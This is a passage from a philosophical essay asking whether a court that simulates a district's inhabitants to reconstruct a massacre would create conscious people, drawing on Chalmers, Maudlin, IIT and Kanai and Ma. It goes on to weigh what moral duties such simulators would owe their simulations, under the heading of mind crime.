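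The Predictor also has to finish before the real person starts deliberating. Neal mentions that a slow Predictor could gain time by putting the participant in a strong gravitational field, where time passes more slowly, although he calls such methods "utterly impractical".

Unlike Neal's participant, the official spends his day among other people. If a villager insults him at noon, it might change what he does in the evening. The court must then predict the villager too, who may have been angry because of a quarrel with somebody else. Suppose the official's decision depends on 1,000 earlier choices by people around him. If the court predicts each one independently with an accuracy of 0.9999, it will get them all right only about 90 percent of the time. If it uses statistics with an accuracy of 0.8 instead, it will get even ten choices in a row right only about 11 percent of the time. The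 court could save effort by using rough models of the villagers who didn't affect the official's decision, but it would have to know which villagers those were.

If Neal is right, a near-perfect record at difficult choices would be evidence that somebody was running people, but a poor record wouldn't be evidence against it. In the 2006 paper, he points out that a Predictor could simulate every participant very accurately and then employ a careless assistant who often fills the boxes wrongly. The Predictor might then be right only 70 percent of the time, like the program that predicted typing.

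No one has tested this on human beings, because no one can predict them that well. Neal describes an easy case in which the participants are AI systems running on ordinary digital computers. The Predictor could copy the system and its artificial surroundings, run the copy on a faster computer, and get a perfect prediction. This shows that running a copy would be enough, but not that it is necessary.

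### Ways to avoid running anyone

Suppose the court had a lookup table that listed what the official would do in every situation he could meet. The court could predict his actions by finding the right row, without computing any of his thoughts. But a complete table would be impossibly large. If only two different things could happen to the official each minute, the number of possible histories would double every minute and exceed 10¹²² after 406 minutes, or less than seven hours. According to estimates that Aaronson cites, the observable universe can hold roughly that many bits of information.

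A table that covered only a few situations could be much smaller, but somebody would still have to fill it in. They could copy the entries from records of what the official did, but then the table would contain only what the court could already have known. They could simulate him in each situation and record what he did, but then they would have run him once for each row. If they filled in the table at random and happened to get everything right, the court would have no reason to trust it. If they could work out the entries without running him, the court could use the same method and wouldn't need the table.

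A lookup table doesn't remove the need to simulate people, although it might reduce how often anyone has to do it. A hundred courts could use the same table after one set of simulations.

The court could also try to calculate the probabilities directly. Nobody has to roll 1,000 dice to work out that the total will be within about 106 of 3,500 roughly 95 percent of the time. If a similar calculation worked for the official, the court could get its 63 percent without simulating any massacres. It works for dice because they don't affect one another and only the total matters. The memories, moods and conversations that lead to a decision do affect one another. Unless the court can simplify the problem, it has to either work through every combination of these, which amounts to running them all, or run a sample. It could also treat similar combinations as the same, but then it might lose the detail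 that determined the decision.

Yudkowsky considers the objection that a model full of such abstractions couldn't be conscious. He replies that this would be very convenient, but nobody knows it is true. An element marked "abstract" is still part of the computation and still interacts with the rest, and the whole system might be sentient. This is a good reason to be careful, but a weak argument that a probability distribution over many possible officials is a person.

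A coarser model seems more promising. The court could leave out the molecules in the official's brain and keep the neurons, or leave out most of the chemistry inside each neuron and keep track of when it fires. Either might require far less computation. But if the model computes his thoughts one after another, a functionalist will still think it contains a conscious person.

To avoid this, the court would have to simplify the thinking itself. It might treat the official as a frightened man who dislikes the villagers and usually obeys orders. We often predict our friends well in much this way. But suppose that on the evening of the massacre he might remember a promise he once made to his mother. The court can add the promise to the model, then everything else that might occur to him and whatever determines when each thought comes to mind. Each addition could make the model more accurate, but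 also more like a mind. Yudkowsky asks whether a human mind is the simplest kind that can be sentient. If it isn't, even a model much simpler than the official might be a person.

Finally, it might be possible to calculate the official's choice in the evening directly from the state of his brain in the morning, without simulating the hours between. Such shortcuts exist for simpler systems. If a single planet orbits a star, an astronomer can calculate where it will be in a hundred years without calculating where it will be on every day until then.

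According to the *time hierarchy theorem*, no single method can simulate every program in significantly fewer steps than the program itself takes. Aaronson points out that simulation doesn't need many more steps either, since one program can simulate every program that takes n² steps in only about n to the power 2.0001 steps. So a lack of computing power wouldn't stop one person from predicting another.

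But the theorem is about methods that work for every possible program, and the court only needs one that works for human brains, or even just for the official's. The theorem also limits the number of steps but doesn't determine what they are. A calculation could take as long as the official's own thinking and still reach his choice by a different route, with nothing in it that corresponds to his fear or hesitation.

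A discussion of Newcomb's problem on the physics website Constructor Theory suggests another difficulty. People sometimes create new knowledge in order to make a choice, and nobody can know it beforehand. Suppose the official gives the order because he has thought of a new way to hide the bodies. A machine that predicts his choice by working out the same plan must invent it too. Some of the thinking then happens inside the machine, but it doesn't have to be the official's thinking. Two mathematicians can discover the same proof in very different ways, and the machine might come up with the plan without computing how he felt about it.

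None of these alternatives clearly gives the court near-certainty about a difficult choice without running the person. Neal's conclusion is plausible but still unproven, because his argument depends partly on nobody having described a shortcut that works, and nobody has shown that one is impossible.

### How much detail each use needs

If the documents don't show what the official did, the court can at least use statistics to find out how often similar men in similar positions gave such orders. But if he could easily have decided either way, and the court wants to be nearly certain about him in particular, it probably has to compute his thoughts and those of everyone who significantly influenced him that day.

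Counterfactual runs need at least as much detail about his thinking. The court can compare him with officials who gave orders without being threatened, but it would learn about officials in general, and his defence is about what the threat did to him. The court may be able to simulate less time, though. If the threat arrived on the morning of the massacre, it could start the run just before then and leave out the rest of the year.

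Simulators who want to test someone's character don't need an accurate copy of anyone, but statistical prediction won't work, because it creates nobody to test, reward or punish. They have to simulate someone in enough detail that there is a person to judge, and how much detail that takes depends on what makes a mind conscious.

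## Whether the people in the simulation would be conscious

Suppose the court simulates the district's people neuron by neuron. When a soldier shoots a simulated villager, the computer calculates the signals her nerves send to her brain and how her brain responds, and she screams. We can't tell from the scream whether she feels anything, because the calculation would produce it either way. Philosophers therefore start with a living human brain, which they are surer is conscious, and ask how much of it someone could change without removing the experience.

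### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers gave the classic version of this argument in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). In it, surgeons replace one neuron in a real villager's brain with a silicon chip. The chip responds to the neighbouring neurons with the same signals, at the same moments, as the old cell did, so the rest of her brain carries on as before. The surgeons then replace the other neurons one by one until all 86 billion or so are gone. She looks at a red cloth the whole time, and at every stage she says that it looks bright red, because the same signals reach her mouth.

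Anyone who thinks the finished silicon brain feels nothing has to explain how her experience disappeared. If it vanished all at once, the loss of a single neuron took her from vivid colour to nothing, although she had lost many similar neurons before without any such effect. If it faded gradually, then halfway through, the cloth would look pale pink to her while she sincerely called it bright red. She would be wrong about her own experience even though she was attentive and reasoning perfectly well. Chalmers finds both possibilities hard to believe and concludes that her experience would have stayed the same.

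In a second thought experiment, her experience might change instead of disappearing. The surgeons build a silicon duplicate of part of her visual system, leave the original in place, and install a switch between them. If the cloth looked red through the neurons and blue through the chips, flicking the switch back and forth would make it alternate between red and blue for her. She would never notice, because her memory, judgement and speech would work just as they would have without the switch.

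Chalmers thinks that experience accompanies functional organisation by a law of nature, not by logical necessity. He can therefore agree with functionalists that the silicon brain is conscious without believing that pain is just a functional role.

The villager's own reports are no evidence either way, because the chips would make her say the same things whether or not she felt anything. The argument therefore depends on how hard it is to believe that a rational person could be so wrong about her own experience. Some patients with brain damage are blind and insist that they can see, but their thinking is impaired in a way that the villager's is not.

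The argument also ends with a head full of chips that send signals to one another, but the court's villager has no chips. One computer stores the numbers that describe her neurons and updates them in turn. A functionalist can respond by continuing the replacement, so that one processor takes over the work of two chips, then four, and eventually all of them. Her behaviour stays the same throughout, so anyone who thinks her experience has disappeared again has to say at which stage. If it never does, a villager whom the court simulates neuron by neuron is in pain when she screams, and the 126,000 simulated people who die in the court's runs are conscious when they die.

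A functionalist could still object that a neuron-by-neuron simulation is too coarse, if the role that pain plays depends on chemistry inside the cells.

### Simulated storms

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that we have no more reason to expect a simulated brain to produce real pain than to expect a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) repeats the objection and adds that a perfect simulation of a kidney doesn't produce urine. It concludes that a model can capture everything about how a brain processes information without explaining why any of it feels like something.

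A simulated storm contains no water, but some things survive the loss of their material. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) contrasts a tikka masala, which nobody can eat as a computer model, with currency, which people can spend in digital form. The storm objection works only if pain is like the curry rather than the money. We can't settle this from Searle's example, because everyone already agrees about storms. Chalmers argues in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* that the right kind of computational structure is enough for a mind. The replacement argument is a reason to believe him about pain, and nobody could construct a similar argument about storms.

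No one can explain how a computation could produce pain, or how neurons do. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, admits that he can't understand how either pulses of water in pipes or electrochemical impulses in neurons could give rise to toothaches. He therefore gives no weight to the feeling that pipes are the wrong sort of material to produce consciousness.

Searle also imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. In Maudlin's version, the man carries out by hand a program that is supposed to produce a toothache. We wouldn't expect his own tooth to hurt. If anyone felt pain, it would be someone else, whose mind depended on the man's calculations the way his own mind depends on his neurons. So if the court's clerks worked out the wounded villager's brain activity with pencil and paper, she might be in pain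 even though they felt nothing.

### Integrated information theory

*Integrated information theory* (IIT), proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, offers a more developed reason to deny that she feels anything. The theory starts from features it attributes to every experience, such as unity, and derives the properties a physical system must have to be conscious. Its central quantity, Φ, measures how far the causal powers of a whole system exceed those of its parts. If cutting a system in two would not change how its present state constrains its past and future, its Φ is zero and, according to IIT, it has no experience of its own.

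On this theory, whether a machine is conscious depends on how its physical components affect one another, not on what it calculates. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes two systems that Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch used to illustrate this. Both do the same job, but one has a Φ above zero, while the other, which has more components and passes signals only forwards, has a Φ of zero. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Koch concluded that even computers running faithful simulations of the human brain "would experience next to nothing".

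Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, analysed a case much like the court's. They compared a system of simple on-off units with a basic stored-program computer, made of the same kind of units, that simulated it perfectly. Applying the theory to both, they found that the two would have different experiences, whatever the simulated system did. They concluded that a computer could simulate all our behaviour, and possibly even our neurons, without having our experience.

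This shows what the theory implies, but it can't show that the theory is true. If it is, the court's choice of hardware could determine how much the villagers suffer. They would scream and beg in exactly the same way on any machine that ran the simulation, but they would feel next to nothing on an ordinary computer and might feel everything on one with a physical component for every neuron, connected as the neurons are.

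This also makes the theory hard to accept. If surgeons gradually moved the villager's brain activity from separate chips to a single processor, her Φ would collapse at some point while she went on describing the red cloth. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* uses variations on the replacement argument against the theory. Supporters can accept the result, since they never thought behaviour was a reliable guide to experience. But scientists mostly test theories of consciousness by asking people what they experience, and it would be awkward if a correct theory implied that someone could give all the right answers and experience almost nothing.

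### Living bodies, copying and resetting

Other critics think that only living things can be conscious. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. Brains evolved to keep bodies alive, and on this view feelings such as hunger and fear are part of that work, which extends down to the metabolism of single cells. A computer doesn't have to keep a body alive, so by this argument it could calculate that the official is starving without anyone feeling hunger.

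This view, which philosophers call *biological naturalism*, also casts doubt on the first step of the replacement argument. Besides passing on signals, a neuron has to take in nutrients and clear away waste, and some neuroscientists have suggested that neurons sometimes fire partly to manage their energy supply. If so, a chip that always fired when the neuron would have fired might need something like a metabolism. If only another living thing can perfectly replace a living neuron, we can't draw conclusions about computers from the argument.

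Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, reply that biological naturalists have to say what the biology contributes. If metabolism matters because it gives a creature needs that shape everything it perceives and does, the court can include those needs and their effects in the simulation. Its simulated official has a body, gets hungry, and dies if he doesn't eat. If the chemistry itself matters, naturalists have to explain why only this chemistry can produce feeling. That demand is fair, but biological naturalists could be right even if they can't yet explain this. Every creature that we are confident is conscious is alive, and functionalists can't fully explain how organisation produces feeling either.

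Even if biological naturalism is true, some ways of re-enacting the past could harm conscious people. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* accepts that a perfect physical replica of a brain would be conscious if it were a living system, but says that its makers would have created life. So if the court used the flesh-and-blood replicas that Lewis suggested for Newcomb's problem, biological naturalists and functionalists would agree that it had killed people.

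Belrose (2026), in *AIs are not people*, gives a different reason for tying consciousness to life. Belrose, a former AI researcher, points out that people can copy software, reset it and run it again as often as they like. An organism is a unique individual that keeps gathering new experiences and forgetting old ones, and nobody can pause it or restore it from a backup. Belrose argues that this irreversible flow is what life and consciousness are about, and that a mechanism under the complete control of a program can't be conscious however intelligent it seems. The essay is about AI, but its argument applies even better to the simulated official, whom the court resets 1,000 times.

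The possibility of copying someone does not seem to affect what they feel now. Suppose the court runs the simulation once, makes no copies, and melts down the computer afterwards. The wounded villager's simulated brain goes through exactly the same steps as it would if the court had kept a backup. If surgeons could restore a human brain to its state of the day before, their patients would presumably still feel pain. Kanai and Ma similarly argue that two systems with the same organisation would be two cases of the same process, just as two similar brains belong to two people. Copying and pausing raise difficult questions about identity and continuity over time, but a being that can be copied and paused could still be conscious.

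Maudlin imagines a computer that pauses for so long between steps that it carries out only one every 1,000 years, and it lies in scattered pieces for 999 of them. Anyone who thinks that running the right program is enough to produce a toothache has to accept that this computer could have a toothache lasting billions of years. Maudlin finds this exceedingly odd, but he can't turn that into an objection.

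Belrose could say that the real trouble is control by a program, and that copying is only a symptom. That claim would need its own argument, because the official's neurons also follow laws that the official didn't choose. Belrose also appeals to history, noting that a real banknote differs from a perfect forgery only in its history. But a banknote's history matters because its value depends on who issued it, and a toothache doesn't seem to depend on anything like that.

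*Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion more formally. A *mortal computation* is inseparable from the particular hardware that runs it, so it ends when the hardware does. An ordinary program is immortal in this sense, because someone can always load it onto another machine. The paper argues that if consciousness is a computation at all, it must be a mortal one, which gives initial reason to believe that no current or near-future AI can be conscious. The same reasoning would apply to the court's villagers, since the court can save them and load them elsewhere. The paper leaves open whether someone could build a machine that runs a mortal computation.

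### What a simulation would need to have in common with a brain

Kanai and Ma think that people talk past each other about simulated minds because they use the word "simulation" for several different relations. They distinguish four:

- *External simulation*: an observer interprets the machine's states as standing for something else's states, as a forecaster reads certain numbers as air pressure.
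- *Implementation*: the machine's states correspond to the steps of a computation, and would still do so if the inputs were different.
- *Intrinsic realisation*: the machine implements the computation, and the states in question are real divisions in the machine itself, which make a difference to what it does next.
- *Duplication*: the machine also has the same physical make-up as the original, as an atom-by-atom replica of the official would.

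They argue that if consciousness is computational, it requires intrinsic realisation. External simulation would not be enough, and duplication would not be necessary.

The online essay *The Cacophony Hypothesis* argues that if physical states can create a person merely by counting as the right numbers under some rule of interpretation, then any object can do so, because somebody can always invent a suitable rule. The stones in a courtyard would already be simulating a past massacre, along with every other possible event, and a court's computer that simulated the massacre would only let people see one of those events. The essay concludes that running a simulation can't bring anybody new into existence, and that there is therefore nothing wrong with simulating people who suffer.

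A commenter on the essay gave an answer that seems right. If you simulate your friend Alice, you can find out her favourite flavour of ice cream. You can't find it out from a pebble, because you can't write down the rule that turns the pebble's states into Alice's until you have simulated her somewhere else. Kanai and Ma rule out the pebble by requiring that changes to the machine's states have the right effects. If someone alters the number that represents the villager's fear, the rest of her simulated brain should respond as a frightened brain would, and kicking a pebble has no such effect.

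They illustrate this with a system so small that nobody would think it was conscious. It has two internal values, x and y, and an input u, each of which is 0 or 1:

new x = old y

new y = 1 if exactly one of old x and u is 1, and otherwise 0

The output is x. If the system starts with x = 0 and y = 1 and the input is always 0, its first four outputs are 0, 1, 0, 1. If the first input is 1 instead, they are 0, 1, 1, 1. A computer that stores x and y in two registers and updates them by these rules produces both sequences. It also responds correctly if someone forces y to stay at 0. Kanai and Ma count this as intrinsic realisation.

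They compare it with a device they call a *trace player*, which stores the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and displays it whatever the input is. A complete table of outputs for every possible series of inputs does better, since its outputs always match the original's. But nothing in the table works as y, so nobody can hold y at 0. A lookup table of the official's behaviour would fail in the same way. They also consider a circuit that has a separate component for y at each moment and never uses the same one twice. No single lasting part of the circuit works as y, so it doesn't realise the same organisation, but they leave open whether that difference matters for consciousness.

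Their main result is conditional. Let K(P) be the intrinsic organisation of a system P, and let Q be some conscious property, such as being in pain. Suppose that Q depends only on this organisation:

Q(P) = F(K(P))

If a simulated villager M has the same organisation as a real villager B, then K(M) and K(B) have the same structure, so Q(M) = Q(B). Therefore, if the real villager would be in pain, the simulated one would be too.

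Kanai and Ma acknowledge that the proof follows almost immediately from their definitions. The hard question is whether consciousness depends only on organisation, and they don't try to prove that it does. They also don't claim that ordinary computers can have the right organisation, that biological details are irrelevant, or that IIT is false.

A second version of the result covers imperfect simulations. If two systems' organisations differ by less than ε, and the difference in experience is never more than L times the difference in organisation, then their experiences differ by less than Lε. Nobody knows what L is, or how to measure either kind of difference. But if something like this is true, the court couldn't excuse itself by saying its simulation was slightly inaccurate, because a villager who differs a little from the original would probably still feel pain, only slightly different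 pain.

The framework also leaves open which level of organisation counts. The court's computer has transistors, registers and simulated neurons, all organised in some way. IIT picks the level with the highest Φ and excludes the others. Kanai and Ma question why supporters of IIT treat the hardware components as the basic units, and allow that a system might be conscious at more than one level at once. If so, the villagers could be conscious even though the computer's transistors are not organised like a brain.

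Their work shows that calling the villager a simulation is no argument that she isn't in pain, though it doesn't establish that she is. Anyone who denies that she is in pain has to point to something that real villagers have and she lacks, as supporters of IIT and biological naturalists both try to do.

### What experts think

In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people about the prospects for digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience (*Futures with Digital Minds*, 2025). The participants included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 experts on AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academic specialists. The other four claimed no specific expertise.

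The median participant thought it 90 percent likely that digital minds are possible in principle and 73 percent likely that someone will eventually create one. Only eight of the 66 people who answered the second question put the chance below 50 percent. Caviola and Saad also asked which kinds of computer system could be conscious in principle. Brain simulations, the kind most like the court's villagers, had the highest median, 88 percent, compared with 70 percent for machine-learning systems.

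These figures probably overstate how widely people hold such views. Caviola and Saad recruited partly through research groups that study digital minds, and they warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find the subject plausible or important. They also cite a 2020 survey in which only 36 percent of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards functionalism, though it was the most popular view of consciousness. The two results are compatible, because someone can reject functionalism and still think that some computer could be conscious. Caviola and Saad's participants mostly gave familiar arguments, including gradual replacement, so their confidence adds little to those arguments.

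### Runs that follow a record

Now suppose the court makes a replay, in which a stored record sets the state of every simulated neuron. The same neurons fire in the same order and the villager screams at the same moment, so a viewer couldn't tell the replay from the original run.

Many functionalists would say that nobody is in pain this time, because they define pain by its causes and effects. In the replay the wound doesn't cause anything, because the record has already fixed what comes next. If someone edited the replay so that the bullet missed, the villager would still go into the same state and scream.

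The philosopher Arnold Zuboff wrote a story in which experimenters go further. They cut the connections between a brain's neurons, attach to each neuron a cartridge that makes it fire at the right moments, and eventually scatter the neurons across the universe. In an ordinary brain, one neuron may fire because another did, but with the cartridges each neuron fires regardless of what the others do. Maudlin concludes in a footnote that the scattered neurons have no functional roles, so a functionalist has no reason to think that they have experiences. The same applies to the replayed villager, whose record works like the cartridges.

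But this answer makes a present pain depend on what would have happened if things had been different, which is strange. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) says that whether a system is computing something depends on what it would have done with other inputs, but whether someone is conscious doesn't seem to. If a drug affected only neurons that weren't going to fire anyway, we wouldn't expect the patient to notice.

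Maudlin designed an imaginary machine to make this difficulty as sharp as possible. Suppose some program produces a toothache whenever a machine runs it on a certain input. One such machine, which Maudlin calls Klara, stores its data in a row of water troughs, with a full trough for 1 and an empty one for 0. As Klara runs the program, it visits the troughs in a particular order and fills or empties some of them. Maudlin rearranges the troughs so that this order runs from left to right, with pipes to connect any that Klara visits twice.

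A much simpler machine can do the same thing to the troughs. An arm moves from left to right, filling some with a hose and knocking the plugs out of others. It does this whatever is in the troughs, so it isn't computing anything. It is replaying Klara's run, and even someone who thinks the right computation produces a toothache has no reason to think the arm has one.

Maudlin then puts a float in each trough and connects it by a chain to a spare copy of Klara. A wooden block holds each copy frozen at the stage Klara would have reached at that trough. The float stays still if the water is at the expected level. Otherwise, the float moves and the chain pulls out the block, so that copy of Klara takes over and the arm stops. Maudlin calls the whole machine Olympia. It responds correctly to every possible input, so it is running the program. But on the original input, no float moves, every copy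 of Klara stands still, and the only activity is the arm passing over the troughs, as it did before.

This creates a conflict between three claims that many people would like to accept:

1. Running the right program is enough to produce a toothache.
2. A machine that isn't computing anything significant can't have a toothache.
3. Whether a machine has a toothache at a given time depends only on what is physically happening in it at that time.

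According to the first claim, Olympia has a toothache. According to the second, the arm alone doesn't. But the same things happen in both cases, so the third claim implies that either both have a toothache or neither does. Maudlin makes the conflict more vivid by letting the chains rust. At some point they become too weak to pull out the blocks, and Olympia is no longer running the program. Nothing pulls on the chains before or after that point. Someone who gives up the third claim must believe that the toothache stops when the chains become too weak, even though nothing else in the machine has changed.

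Maudlin would give up the first claim. He denies that running a program is enough regardless of what the machine's parts are doing. He doesn't deny that silicon brains could be conscious, since signals do pass between their parts. He also points out that defenders of computer consciousness can't easily reject the third claim, because the replacement argument relies on a similar idea, that swapping neurons for chips is unlikely to matter if the pattern of activity stays the same. Anyone who thinks a rusty chain can end a toothache should be less sure that the swap wouldn't matter.

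Several philosophers have tried to save the computational view. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, argues that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm and the actual computation. *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (2016) reports an objection by Colin Klein, who compares Olympia to an oracle machine, which gets some of its answers from outside instead of working them out. Someone has to know what Klara did before they can set up the arm, so Olympia may not be the right kind of computation for consciousness. *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007) argues instead that a machine whose backup parts are disconnected still carries out some related computation, which might be enough for consciousness.

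Kanai and Ma's solution may be the neatest. They agree that how a system would respond to changes matters, but they count only the parts that help produce its present state. In their small two-register system, the computer reads and rewrites y at every step, and y is also the part that would respond if someone changed it. Olympia's frozen copies do nothing during the run, so they don't count. On this account, the rusting chains make no difference, and neither Olympia nor the arm has a toothache until one of the copies starts to move.

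### Computing only the suspect

A court could have good reasons to mix the two methods. Suppose it has computed one full run of the district, in which the official gave the order, and has stored every neuron's activity. It wants to know whether he would still have given the order if he had slept badly, or remembered a promise he once made to his mother. In each of 999 more runs, it changes only his brain, computes him, and replays the other 999 people from the record. In total, it computes 1,000 people once and the official another 999 times, which makes 1,999 simulated lives instead of a million, and 200 deaths instead of 126,000.

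The villagers in these runs can't respond to anything new. If the official told a guard to load his rifle in the first run, and tells him to go home in the second, the guard loads his rifle anyway. So the results are useful only until the official does something different that somebody would have noticed. That may be enough if the court only wants to know whether the official gives the order, because it can stop the run as soon as he refuses. But if he changes his mind at breakfast and is unusually kind to his cook, the court can't use the results from the rest of the day.

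The court's engineers could fix this by adding a program that checks whether each villager's surroundings still match the record. Each villager would be a replay until the surroundings stopped matching, and then the program would start computing that villager's brain from its current state. The engineers would have built an Olympia for every villager, even though they were only trying to save computing power.

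Functionalists would agree that the official is conscious in all of these runs, provided that the court simulates him in enough detail, but they would disagree about the villagers. Someone who thinks that running the right program is enough for consciousness would have to say that the villagers are conscious if the backup program is ready and unconscious if the engineers forgot to switch it on, even on a day when nothing triggers it. Maudlin's argument and Kanai and Ma's account both suggest that the villagers feel nothing while the replay continues. On Kanai and Ma's account, a villager could become conscious halfway through a conversation because the official said something unexpected, and she would remember a morning that she had not experienced in that run.

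But if experience only requires the right brain states in the right order, all 1,000 people are conscious in every run, and the replayed villagers still experience everything that happens to them.

Under IIT, both the official and the villagers would feel next to nothing if the court uses an ordinary computer. On hardware built like a brain, the official might be conscious, but the villagers might not be, because a record that forces every component into its next state leaves the components with no influence on one another. Biological naturalists would say that no one in the simulation feels anything. Belrose would agree, on the grounds that a person the court can replay on demand is about as far from a living creature as possible.

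Replaying the villagers from a record also requires computing them at least once, because the court has no records of what the real villagers' neurons did. If functionalism is right, 200 conscious people die in that first run, and replaying the record only avoids killing more. Whether an exact repetition would have added any suffering is a separate question, which affects what the court owes them.

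The court could at least make the later runs safer by deleting the villagers' recorded brain activity and keeping only their words and movements. The simulation would then contain moving figures without brains, which would not feel a villager's pain under any of these theories. The official would notice no difference, and if functionalism is right, he would be the only person in the district who felt anything.

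## What simulators would owe the people they simulate

In his book *Reality+*, Chalmers imagines an intelligence agency that creates simulated people with fully working simulated brains and tortures them to learn how human beings react. He argues that whether this is wrong depends entirely on the victims' mental lives. If they are conscious and suffer, the agency has done something horrific, but if they experience nothing, it may have done nothing wrong. Cosmologists already simulate the history of galaxies without permission from an ethics board, because simulated galaxies contain nobody who could be hurt.

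The court runs the simulation to find out whether the official gave the order, and the massacre is a by-product. Unlike the agency, the court doesn't want anyone to suffer. Its motive is better, but that doesn't help the simulated villagers who are shot.

### Who counts

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status if they differ only in what they are made of (the *principle of substrate non-discrimination*) or only in how they came to exist (the *principle of ontogeny non-discrimination*).

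They argue that rejecting the first principle would be much like racism, because whether a being is made of silicon or carbon matters no more in itself than skin colour does. Most people already accept the second principle for human beings. Even opponents of human cloning generally agree that a cloned child would have the same moral status as any other child.

Neither principle implies that a computer can be conscious, so a biological naturalist could accept both and still think the court had hurt no one. But if the villagers do feel what real villagers would have felt, the court can't excuse itself by saying that they are only software or that it made them. Having made them may even add to its obligations. Parents have duties to their own child that they wouldn't have to an identical child who wasn't theirs, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky allow that the creators of an artificial mind might have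 similar special duties to it.

Philosophers disagree about what gives a being moral status. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda*, many tie it closely to sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Others think any kind of consciousness is enough. Still others tie it to certain kinds of desire or agency, which a being might have without sentience.

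Chalmers defends consciousness as the basis of moral status, using variations on the trolley problem. In one, a runaway trolley will kill a conscious human unless the driver switches it to a track where it will kill five *zombies*, near-duplicates of human beings who have no conscious experience. Most of the people he has polled would kill the zombies. He also imagines *Vulcans*, who perceive, think and pursue goals but never feel pleasure or pain. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour on the way to work, and concludes that a being can matter without being able to suffer. He is less sure that unconscious beings never matter. His intuition wavers when the choice is between one conscious chicken and a planet of zombies, and a later paper, *Sentience and Moral Status*, somewhat qualifies his claim that only conscious beings have moral status.

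If functionalism is right, a villager whom the court simulates neuron by neuron has sentience, consciousness and agency, so it doesn't matter which of them is the basis of moral status. But it would matter if the court's engineers removed her ability to feel pain or fear. Someone who cares only about sentience might then stop objecting, but on Chalmers's view it would still be wrong to kill her. She would also be poor evidence, because without fear she wouldn't run from soldiers as the original villager did.

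The agency view matters most if functionalism is wrong, because the simulated villagers might then feel nothing but still make plans, weigh reasons and beg for their lives. Bostrom and Yudkowsky consider a being that is *sapient*, meaning self-aware and responsive to reasons, but has no experiences, and they leave open whether it would have any moral status. So even if a court somehow proved its villagers unconscious, it would still have to justify how it treated them.

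If simulated people have the same moral status as we do, the court needs an extraordinary justification. Chalmers thinks it would be wrong to kill five simulated people to save one ordinary human. He asks anyone who finds this absurd to imagine that we are simulated and our simulators want to kill five of us to save one of themselves. He also finds it implausible that people would count for less because their simulation was brief. The court would be killing 126,000 simulated people to find out who was responsible for the real massacre, and it would save no one, since the 200 real victims are already dead.

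Running the simulation quickly would not reduce the suffering in it. The planetary computer could get through the court's million person-years in a few trillionths of a second, but the simulated people would still live through all of them. Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose, without arguing for it, that when the length of an experience matters morally, it should be measured by how long the experience lasts for the person having it. By that principle, if a villager experiences an hour of dying, it counts as an hour of suffering even if the computer simulates it in far less time.

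### Not knowing whether they are conscious

The judges won't know whether the villagers are conscious, but they could multiply the number of simulated deaths by the probability that those deaths count. At a probability of 1 percent, the expected toll is 1,260, more than six times that of the massacre they are investigating. The expected toll falls below 200 only if the probability is below 1 in 630. The median participant in Caviola and Saad's survey thought it 88 percent likely that brain simulations could be conscious in principle, so a judge would need a very strong argument to put the probability that low.

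This kind of arithmetic can be taken too far. A commenter on *Mindcrime*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, suspects that any sufficiently large computation, even a multiplication, would accidentally create sentient life. A court that gave weight to every such suspicion might never dare to run a computer. But we have a particular reason to suspect that the villagers are people, which we lack for a multiplication, because they are neuron-by-neuron copies of the kind of thing we are surest is conscious.

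### Four kinds of mind crime

*Mind crime* is Nick Bostrom's term for wrongs done to conscious beings inside a computation. Arbital mainly discusses AI systems that might commit it by accident. The court creates its people on purpose, and it could wrong them in at least four ways.

The most obvious way simulators could wrong the people they simulate is by making them suffer. The massacres kill 126,000 people. Another 504,000 survive one, and many of them lose a child or a parent. Even in the 370 peaceful runs, people have toothaches and bury their relatives. The court might reply that the year also includes weddings and good harvests, and that none of these people would have existed otherwise. That may be a fair defence of the peaceful runs, but it doesn't excuse the runs with massacres, because parents who give a child a happy year aren't entitled to have the child killed.

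The court would bear some responsibility for the deaths, even if it argued that it killed nobody because the simulated official gave the order and the simulated soldiers obeyed. The court chose the starting points, computed every bullet, and could have stopped at any moment. By the five-hundredth run, it also knew roughly how often the massacre would happen.

The second wrong is ending the run. If nobody dies of anything except the massacre, 874,000 people are still alive when the court switches off their world. They don't feel it happen, so someone who cares only about suffering might not object. Arbital discusses a similar case, in which an AI contains conscious parts that can't suffer but die whenever the AI replaces them, and suggests that this might be a less severe catastrophe. But to Chalmers, it seems monstrous to kill a Vulcan even though it can't suffer. If he is right, switching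 off the runs could be the worst thing the court does, since it ends about seven times as many lives as the massacres.

These figures also leave out the runs the court rejects. It can use only those that fit the evidence, and it often can't tell which ones will fit until it has run them. Yudkowsky worries about an AI that tests trillions of hypotheses, some of them detailed enough to be people, "who die when they are disproven". If one trial run in a hundred matches the records, the court has to start 100,000 runs to get its 1,000, and it discards 99 million people, some of them perhaps over a mismatch as small as a letter arriving on the wrong day. Yudkowsky grants that someone might try to justify such deaths by the stakes for the future, but he says anyone who would balk at killing a million people with a nuclear weapon should balk at this too.

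The court could save people's final states instead of deleting them. Turchin allows 10¹⁵ bytes for a mind, so saving the 874,000 survivors would take a little under 10²¹ bytes. A saved villager isn't clearly dead, because someone might restart her. But if nobody ever does, it is hard to see how being saved has benefited her.

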